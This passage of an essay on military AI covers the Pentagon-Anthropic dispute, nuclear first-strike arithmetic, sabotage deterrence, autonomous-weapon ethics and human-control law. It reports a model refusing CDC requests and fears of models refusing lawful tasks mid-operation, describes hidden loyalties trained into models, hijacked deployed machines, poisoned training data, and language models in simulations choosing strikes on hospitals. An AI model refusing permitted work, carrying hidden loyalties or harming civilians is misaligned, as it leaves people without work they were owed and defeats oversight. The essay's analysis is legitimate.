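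Those successes come mostly from problems whose answers someone can check, such as proofs and forecasts. A war plan gets one trial, against an opponent who may have read the same forecast. The sceptics' case about data and deception is therefore stronger than their case about reasoning.

Their point about aims also holds, though more for a political reason than a technical one. A future system might predict what a president would want better than the president's staff could, but leaders often disagree about what a war is for, or change their minds once they see the losses. Software can explain the options and show their consequences. If it also chooses among them, the state may gain military power while its government loses control of what that power is used for.

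### Armed forces that can't absorb the technology

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared an army that can't absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. An army may need new data links, different training and fewer layers of approval before it can benefit from faster planning.

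Factories were similarly slow to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric motors and kept everything else the same. They gained much more when they later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. An army that uses AI to write the same briefings faster has not yet reorganized its work in this way.

The same effect can cancel a large technical gain. Suppose a strike takes ten hours to plan, of which staff spend four on analysis and six waiting for data, meetings and signatures. Software that makes the analysis instant cuts the total to six hours. If a rival's worse software takes two hours for the analysis, but the rival has cut the waiting to one hour, it can plan its strike in three.

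This limit looks temporary because governments can remove it without a scientific discovery, and defeat gives them a strong reason to do so. Ukraine has rebuilt much of its army around drones while fighting. Better AI should also help, because an organisation has to change less to use an agent that can read its old databases and fill in its existing forms. In peacetime, though, reform can take longer than a lead in AI lasts.

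### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most governments can't build the best models, so they buy access from companies. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, showed how a supplier's terms can become a military problem. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

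The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the American war against Iran began the next day.

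The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a company shouldn't hold a veto. A model that refuses a lawful task mid-operation could get soldiers killed. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business. But he says a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty the military shouldn't have to accept. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

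Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The health agency had been using a version built for the public, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

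The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

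At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is sound, but it applies to every supplier's models and is also a reason for caution about autonomous weapons. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The case was still open in November.

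Whoever wins in court, the Pentagon had become too dependent on Claude to stop using it at once. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. Six months is much longer than the war's main bombing campaign, which lasted 38 days.

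Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that states treat models as replaceable parts. A government would own the software that sends tasks to models, checks their answers, keeps the records and authorises action. If a supplier withdrew or changed its model, the military could switch to another. The design is sensible, though Wei and Shu have not tested it. Payne's war games showed that different models behave differently, so the military would have to repeat much of its testing before trusting a replacement with the same authority.

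This limit looks temporary for the United States. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and a government with money and legal powers can build its own models or compel companies to help. A country without a leading AI industry has fewer options. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones, because using a rival's commercial service in its military would be too risky.

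### Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, one launcher survives. The chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attack that must destroy every launcher would therefore fail almost two times in three.

To be 95% confident of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95% against each, or one miss in 2,000. It also has to know that rate in advance, and it can't rehearse the attack. If the true rate is 98% instead of 99%, the chance of destroying every launcher falls from 37% to 13%. It falls by about the same amount if the rate stays at 99% but the defender doubles its launchers to 200.

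Failures in a real attack would be correlated. Pimpale notes that a state on high alert sends its submarines and mobile launchers out of their bases, which at once makes them all harder to find. A spy's warning or a flaw in the attacker's tracking software would also affect many launchers together. The table below compares three attacks that each destroy 99% of launchers on average.

| How failures occur | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Average survivors when the attack fails |
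|---|---|---|---|
| Each launcher independently | 1 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 10% chance that the defender is on alert | 1 | 86% | 7 |
| 1% chance that the whole attack fails | 1 | 99% | 100 |

In the second row, the attacker has a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher if the defender is at low alert, and about a 90% chance if it is on alert. The average probability stays the same, but the failures cluster where the defender has had a warning. The attacker is then more likely to succeed completely, but faces much heavier retaliation if it doesn't.

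Correlation can therefore make a first strike more tempting. A defender can reduce that temptation by keeping different kinds of launcher, so that no single discovery exposes all of them. A new ocean sensor might find submarines but would not reveal a truck in a tunnel. If an attacker had a 90% chance of defeating the submarines and an independent 90% chance of defeating the mobile missiles, it would have only an 81% chance of defeating both.

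Missile defence could stop the few warheads that survive a nearly successful first strike, but today's defences are far too small. According to Pimpale's essay, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If four interceptors aim at each warhead and their errors are independent, they have about a 96% chance of stopping it. All 44 would cover eleven warheads, with a 37% chance that at least one got through. A single Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, each with several warheads.

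The essay's answer is thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The orbital ones alone would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, or $100 billion at $1 million each. A superpower could afford the lower figure, so the argument depends heavily on AI making complicated hardware very cheap. Rivals would also notice 100,000 new satellites, although the essay suggests that an attacker might disguise them, for example as data centres.

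Nuclear retaliation looks like a firm limit on what AI could achieve for as long as an attacker needs near-perfect tracking, near-perfect weapons and a large new defence system at the same time. The limit is not necessarily permanent, because nothing in physics guarantees that submarines will stay hidden. Even without firing, a state could gain some advantage if its rivals believed that it could disarm them. They might give way in a crisis, but they might also add launchers, raise their alert levels or automate their retaliation.

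### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals would act long before one state could disarm the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which has supplied the Pentagon. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build an AI powerful enough for a strategic monopoly, they argue, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state expects this, none would try.

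A rival would first spy on the project, and might then secretly use insiders or hackers to corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If this didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large data centres are hard to hide and very expensive to bury, so their owners can't reliably protect them. They also argue that the threat of sabotage already exists, and that states should make it less dangerous by agreeing on red lines, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities.

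A rival's decision to attack depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Call that loss L and the chance that the project produces it q. If sabotage works with probability s and costs the attacker W, including the risk of war, it pays when

s × q × L > W

Suppose sabotage works half the time, and attempting it sets the state back 100 units whether or not it works. If the state would lose 1,000 units from a rival's monopoly, it should attack once it thinks the chance of a monopoly is above 20%. If the AI would give the rival only a moderate advantage and the state would lose 150 units, attacking is never worthwhile, even when the state is certain the rival will gain that advantage. Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without these numbers. The weaker state has little reason to attack when AI improves gradually, but a strong reason when a sudden jump would bring decisive advantage.

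The threat may therefore fail to stop a state from building a lead slowly. The state could improve its targeting software, then its drones, then its submarine detection, with no single step alarming enough to justify an attack. Leading AI companies have openly worked to automate their own research, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a path to monopoly. No state is publicly known to have disabled one of their projects in response. Rivals may think the danger is still distant, or they may be less willing to attack than the theory assumes.

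Secrecy is another difficulty, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery made inside a small data centre could be almost impossible to detect from outside. A rival might therefore miss the dangerous project, or bomb a data centre that was running customer services.

Covert sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But if the victim thinks its model failed by accident, it won't know it is being warned to stop. A government that fears sabotage might also blame a rival for an ordinary software fault and retaliate. Open attacks are a clearer warning but carry a greater risk of war.

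Sabotage usually delays a project instead of ending it. If an attack delays a leader by six months and the leader is two years ahead, the rival needs four attacks to catch up. If each attack carries an independent 10% risk of starting a war, four attacks carry a risk of about 34%. The leader may also have nuclear weapons, and could threaten to use them if anyone bombs its data centres.

Attacks on training would do little against systems already in service. An army can keep copies of a trained model in many places and use them to run a campaign loop for years. It could also increase its advantage by organising better and building more factories, neither of which requires a new training run that a rival could sabotage.

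## Is it wrong to let such a system use force?

A state might be wrong to let a closed loop kill people even if it gave the state a military advantage. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, divides the objections into two types. Some depend on the limits of current technology, so better engineering might answer them. Others would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target. Whether machines would kill fewer people wrongly depends on how well they work. The objections about responsibility and dignity mostly don't depend on this, and the worries about easier wars and power at home grow as the machines improve.

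### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

The best-known objection is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has correctly identified the surrender, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a pilot who did this with a war crime, but Sparrow thinks they could not fairly charge anyone for the aircraft's attack.

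Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and the victims' relatives never learn who killed them or why. He then considers who might answer for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict or control what it does after it has learned from experience. The commander's orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. He concludes that using the weapon is unfair either to its victims, if nobody is blamed, or to the officer who is.

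Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. But the comparison also weakens his argument, because most people would severely blame a commander who sent children to fight, whatever the children then did. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that objections like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent picture of these weapons, in which the machine is independent enough to free its users from blame but not independent enough to take the blame itself. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible if the shell goes astray.

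The usual reply is that commanders already answer for subordinates they don't fully control. They are liable if they knew or should have known that a subordinate was going to commit a crime and did nothing to prevent or punish it. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a commander may not understand the system's programming well enough for a court to say he should have known what it would do.

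But commanders are also responsible for the risks they choose to take. Suppose testers tell a commander that a drone attacks the wrong target about once in 200 missions, and he sends it on 400 missions over a town. He can't know which missions will go wrong, but he can expect about two of them to. He may have a good reason to accept that risk, and it is fair to make him explain it.

Other replies spread the responsibility or assign it to someone more senior. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what the machines do. This answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person has volunteered, but it achieves little if a minister accepts responsibility and never faces consequences.

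The state could also pay compensation whether or not any official was at fault. Heyns suggested putting more weight on the state's own responsibility, or splitting liability among programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians. But if ten people each bear a tenth of the blame, each may have little reason to be careful. Heyns also suggested that governments could assign responsibility before they use a weapon, record every use, and review the footage whenever the weapon kills someone.

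A responsibility gap can also arise without an autonomous machine. A person probably approved the Minab strike, but eight months later the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

All these replies assume the commander approved the version of the system that did the killing. Suppose on 1 March he approves a targeting system that makes a wrongful attack once in 1,000 missions. The system then retrains itself every night on its own damage reports. By 1 June it makes a wrongful attack once in 100 missions, and it bombs a bus. The commander accepted a much smaller risk, and the programmers did not choose the new behaviour. Sparrow's argument is most convincing here, because the system's learning has weakened the connection between these people's decisions and the attack.

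Someone still decided that the system could retrain without a new approval, and could have foreseen that it might get worse. It is fair to hold that person responsible if they could see how the system was changing and had the power to stop it. A stricter rule would require a new approval after every update. But the commander would then have had to approve 92 versions between March and June, and might have given each one as little attention as an officer reviewing 1,440 targets gives each target.

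### Does a machine's decision to kill violate dignity?

Heyns also made an argument that would hold even if the question of responsibility were fully settled. Its main premise is that a decision to kill should come from a person who can recognise what the life is worth and bear the moral burden of ending it. A machine can't do this, so if it decides, the killing wrongs the victim even when it is lawful and the victim is an enemy soldier. Heyns called this an overriding consideration, so if the premise is right, no number of saved lives could justify the weapon.

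The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the argument a legal basis in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Asaro thinks these rules, like the rights to life and due process, presuppose human judgement. He derives a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless a person has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case".

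The obvious reply is that a shell or a mine doesn't grasp the value of a life either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the supposed moral line between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) reaches a similar conclusion, though she sees many strong reasons for a ban. She accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but argues that other weapons can too, and she advises opponents not to rely on the dignity objection alone.

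Asaro could answer that the gunner, not the shell, decides where to fire. Mines are also an awkward example for his critics, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns thinks one reason was that machines lack morality. But gunners often fire at a square on a map without knowing who is there. If respecting the people they kill requires someone to think about each victim, much ordinary shelling and bombing is wrong too. If a general decision is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular valley for two hours might also show enough respect.

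The dignity argument faces a harder test if soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a battle and machines would wrongly kill 60. Anyone who treats dignity as overriding has to prefer the soldiers, even though they would wrongly kill 40 more people. Heyns's position commits him to this, but many people who dislike killer robots would find it hard to explain to the families of the additional 40 victims. Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's view "Prohibitionism" and agrees that it starts from intuitive premises, but looks for an alternative.

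*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who carry it out, because official authorisation and routine wear away their moral restraint. This version of the argument depends less on what a machine can grasp, and researchers could test it by studying how armies behave. It may also apply where officers still approve each strike, as in Gaza, if they really did spend about 20 seconds on each name.

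### Would machines kill fewer people wrongly?

The main moral argument for these weapons comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and machines have none of these motives. Arkin has proposed adding an "ethical governor", a component that would check each attack against the law of war and block unlawful ones. If both parts of the argument hold, machines could comply with the law better than people do.

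Heyns took this seriously. A soldier who sees an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot at once to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. It could also record everything it did. If such machines did better than soldiers, a state might even have a duty to use them, as some human rights groups have argued that armies with precise bombs should use them.

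But obeying the law can require more than self-restraint. Sharkey gives the examples of insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. A person may understand these scenes from social experience, which a list of rules about weapons and uniforms doesn't supply. Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law doesn't require. A machine that always met the legal minimum might commit fewer crimes than soldiers but also spare fewer people it could lawfully kill.

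A 2025 experiment by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute provides some evidence about Arkin's claim. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes 90 simulated air wars, 30 for each of three language models. In every simulation, six invented states, all run by the same model, played for 14 turns. Each state could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

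Drinkall assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, based on the average of three real incidents from the previous ten years. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The last column of the table shows the average expected toll per strike on civilian and dual-use targets.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 and 10–14 |
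|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 67% | 24.9, then 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About 33% | 13.4, then 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 17% | 12.5, then 23.3 |

The models mostly avoided civilian targets. In each simulation, six states took three actions a turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices in total. Choosing at random would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA averaged three or four, or about 1.4% of its choices, and Gemini averaged fewer than one. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically reliable, but GPT-4o's result is too uncertain to distinguish it from either. All three models hit dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Whether such strikes are lawful depends on the circumstances.

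These results count against the idea that a machine will obey the law simply because it isn't afraid. The list named each target plainly, so a model that chose the hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. The expected toll per strike also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones across all three models. The models became more destructive without the exhaustion or loss of friends that may make soldiers more brutal as a war goes on.

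But the experiment didn't test Arkin's proposal, because the models had no governor. A simple rule based on target labels would have blocked all five civilian strikes. In a real war, the rule would work only if targets were labeled correctly, and the target at Minab was not.

Drinkall also had no human players, so the experiment can't show whether machines or soldiers obey the law better, which is the comparison Arkin makes. If officers in the same game had ordered two civilian strikes on average, Gemini would look better than they did and LLaMA worse. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The models are also old now, and nobody had adapted them for military use.

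Machines with a lower error rate than soldiers could still kill more civilians if they fought more often. Suppose soldiers make 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements and machines make five. If a faster loop leads the army to fight 3,000 engagements in the same period, the machines make 15 wrongful attacks instead of 10.

### Do fewer dead soldiers mean more wars?

Autonomous weapons could also cause wars that would not otherwise happen, since an aggressor would lose fewer of its own soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the technology improves, because more capable machines let a government risk fewer soldiers. They expect the effect between equal powers as well. Two rivals may each think they would lose little by shooting at the other's drones, and any of these small clashes could turn into a larger war.

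The best reply is that machines spare the defender's soldiers too. Suppose a government values a neighbour's territory at 100 and has a 60% chance of taking it, but would lose 70 in dead soldiers and public support. It does not invade, because it expects to gain 60 and lose 70. If machines reduce its losses to 20, invasion becomes worthwhile. But if the neighbour buys machines as well and the chance of success falls to 15%, the invader expects to gain 15 and lose 20, so it again does not invade. In this example the defender's machines have to push the invader's chance below 20%. A defender as rich as the invader might manage that, but a poor country facing a rich one probably could not.

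Another reply is that the argument would also rule out precise bombs and high-altitude aircraft, which save soldiers' lives too and which few people think armies should give up. Heyns answered that reducing the danger to one side is different from removing it completely. Once one side faces no danger, it may be more accurate to call the fighting one-sided killing than war. He also questioned the claim that machines replace a bloodier ground invasion. If the public would never have supported the invasion, the alternative to sending machines may be using no force.

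Soldiers also witness what happens in a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that when few people are on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers have a harder time learning what happened, which makes war crimes easier to hide. They recommend that armies keep a substantial human presence in combat, publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons did, and let independent watchdogs into the command centres.

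Remote-controlled drones raise most of the same concerns, but they need many pilots, whom a government has to recruit, pay and keep willing to fight. If closing the loop replaces most of those pilots, the government can fight a war of the same size while asking much less of its own people.

### Armies that can't refuse

Those pilots could also refuse an order to attack their own country's parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on this check in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey them. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced enough soldiers, a leader would need only the machines' obedience. The leader would not have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups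 when they could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI put his orders first, and the army might rush the system into service during a crisis before anyone had settled what it should do if those orders were illegal. The head of an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later bought. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might take over the machines after the army deployed them.

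The danger is greater when every unit runs the same software. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each unit's human commander has a 30% chance of refusing to join. If the commanders decide independently, all ten obey only about 3% of the time. Ten units running the same program would all obey or all refuse, so if the program has a 30% chance of refusing, the plotters get all ten units 70% of the time. Real commanders watch each other and may join whichever side seems to be winning, so the chance that all ten obey is higher than 3%. Soldiers have carried out many coups and have often fired on protesters.

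Law and divided authority could replace the soldiers' refusal. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law, that armies buy it from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to seize power. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. In the example, suppose the plotters needed units from three suppliers, and each supplier's programs had an independent 30% chance of refusing. The plotters would get all three about 34% of the time. That is about half the 70% risk with one supplier but far more than the 3% with human commanders, so the programs would have to refuse much more reliably than the commanders to bring the risk that low.

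It is also hard to specify when a system should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may disagree about which orders are lawful, and few people would want software to decide. A system that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake, which was one of the Pentagon's fears in its dispute with Anthropic. A state that wants this protection must either accept some of these mistakes or require officials from separate branches to agree before anyone uses armed machines at home.

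Forethought's scenarios involve AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, controlling robots that fully replace soldiers. No army is close to that, but a closed campaign loop could weaken the human check much sooner. Today, an order to move troops towards the capital passes through many officers, any of whom might delay it or warn a judge or journalist. If software sent each unit its own instructions, soldiers would still carry the weapons, but far fewer people would see the whole plan in time to object.

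### What would meaningful human control require?

Several of these arguments depend on whether people remain in control of a machine that acts without them. Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control", but for years nobody had explained precisely what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out two conditions that engineers and armies could design for, adapted from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can make people act regardless of the reasons against it, and brainwashing can make them act on somebody else's reasons.

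The "tracking" condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". A weapon meets it if it would act differently when the situation changed in a morally important way, for example by holding fire if children walked into the target area.

Good test results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system might similarly score well by recognising the kind of clearing where missile launchers usually stand, and then attack a farm lorry parked in one.

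The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs, commands or operates the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

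Neither condition requires someone to approve each attack. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer control the car. A commander can likewise exercise control by deciding beforehand where and how to use a weapon. An officer who approves every target without understanding the software doesn't meet the tracing condition, although official documents would describe that officer as in the loop.

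The legal scholar Roorda argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures already give commanders this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come from planning but doubt that the procedures are enough. A rule can make a general responsible for a weapon without giving the general the knowledge to make the necessary judgments, such as whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could hack it, and whether staff could switch it off in time.

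Their account also has limits, which they acknowledge. People can agree on both conditions and still disagree about which moral reasons are relevant or how reliably a weapon must respond to them. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to massacre civilians may have meaningful control of it, which makes the commander clearly guilty but doesn't make the attack any less wrong.

### Control in each of the three loops

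An engagement loop can meet both conditions most easily when its task is narrow. A ship's gun firing over open sea only has to respond to a few morally important facts, mainly whether the approaching object is a missile, an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Its rules stay the same from month to month, so a captain can learn when it is safe to switch it on.

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 failed both conditions, even though its crew approved the shot. The system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software instead of teaching them its limits. In a city, a weapon would also have to respond to surrender, wounds and the presence of children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can sometimes simplify the surroundings instead of improving the machine. A commander can do something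 similar by using a weapon only where there are no civilians.

A campaign loop has to respond to political reasons as well. Suppose a government opens ceasefire talks and wants to avoid humiliating the enemy during them. Software scored by the number of targets destroyed will keep attacking at the same pace, because the talks don't affect its score. Each drone may identify its target correctly and each strike may be lawful, but the campaign as a whole no longer tracks the government's reasons.

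*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how this can happen while people are still approving strikes. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Officers who approve every strike may control the strikes even though nobody controls the course of the war, and a general who can change the software's priorities within an hour may control a campaign without choosing any of the targets.

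Tracing is also harder in a campaign, because a large staff divides knowledge and authority among its members. At Minab, the analysts who had noticed the school apparently lacked the power to stop the strike. For a closed campaign loop to meet the tracing condition, at least one person would need to understand how the software ranks targets and moves forces, and accept responsibility for the result. It would also help if that person had the authority to stop the loop.

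The learning loop is the hardest to keep under control, because the evidence that a system meets the conditions applies only to the version tested. A system that responded to the right features in March may respond to irrelevant ones by June, especially if it has been learning from its own mistaken damage reports, and its commander may no longer understand it.

One could still trace the June bombing back to whoever allowed the nightly retraining, as with the drunk driver. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. A person who knows only that the system will change can't do much to prevent it. An army could meet both conditions by withholding each new version until testers had checked what it responds to and a named officer had learned how it differs from the last one.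 That might be practical four times a year but not every night, and it would mean leaving the learning loop open.

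## What rules limit states, and can anyone check?

No treaty requires an army to test new software and ensure that a named officer understands it before using it. Existing rules mostly concern attacks and weapons, so they cover the engagement loop best and the campaign loop least.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Engagement loop | Campaign loop | Learning loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every state | Every attack | The attacks, but not the movement of forces | Only through later attacks |
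| Duty to review new weapons | Most states by treaty, the US by its own policy | Yes | Doubtful for planning software | Yes, if an update changes the weapon enough |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Yes, with exemptions | Unclear | New tests after changes |
| Senate's proposed minimum | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Yes | Partly | Tests and incident records |
| Instrument planned in Geneva | Nobody yet | Probably | Probably not | Undecided |
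| Trump-Xi understanding | Nobody legally | Perhaps, for "major" actions | Perhaps only the start of an operation | No |

### The law of armed conflict

Three duties matter most. Distinction requires forces to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Most states have accepted detailed versions of these duties in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts the basic duties as customary international law.

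These duties fall on people, because a machine can't hold a legal duty. A commander who switches on a closed engagement loop must judge beforehand whether its attacks will be lawful where and for as long as it will run. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet, because a drone that has lost its link may search for targets for hours as civilians move into the area. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or two. The law requires only what is feasible, but an army has a weak excuse if it couldn't cancel an attack because it chose a weapon it couldn't recall.

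These duties mostly don't apply to a campaign loop until somebody fires. When a planning agent moves twenty drones to a rail yard, it has not attacked anything. The law also does little to limit total civilian deaths. Suppose software proposes 1,000 separate strikes, each likely to kill two civilians and each important enough to justify those deaths. All 1,000 may be lawful, and there is no separate rule for deciding whether 2,000 deaths are too many for the campaign as a whole.

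### Does a system that retrains itself need a new review?

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, and the United States does similar reviews under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results. Software that plans a campaign might count as a "means or method of warfare", but a government could argue that it is a staff tool, like a map.

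The article doesn't specify when an update turns an old weapon into a new one. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons that an army modifies after they pass review. On that reading, retraining a targeting model calls for a new review if it changes what the weapon attacks, but correcting the operator's display does not. But nobody knows how much retraining has changed a model until someone tests the new version. If each nightly update has an independent 1% chance of making a lawful weapon unlawful, the chance of this happening at least once in 92 nights is 60%.

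Lawyers could instead approve limits in advance. They might clear a weapon for use over open sea as long as it makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions. Engineers could then release any version that passed a standard test, and the lawyers would review the weapon again only if the military wanted new targets, new terrain or a looser limit. But only a simulator could test each nightly version against that limit, so the legal review would depend on how realistic the simulator was.

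A state that interprets the duty strictly would therefore keep its learning loop open, but no inspector has the authority to stop a state that interprets it loosely from retraining every night.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to approve each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes the phrase to mean broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person could assess an area, deploy a weapon there and let it operate alone. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

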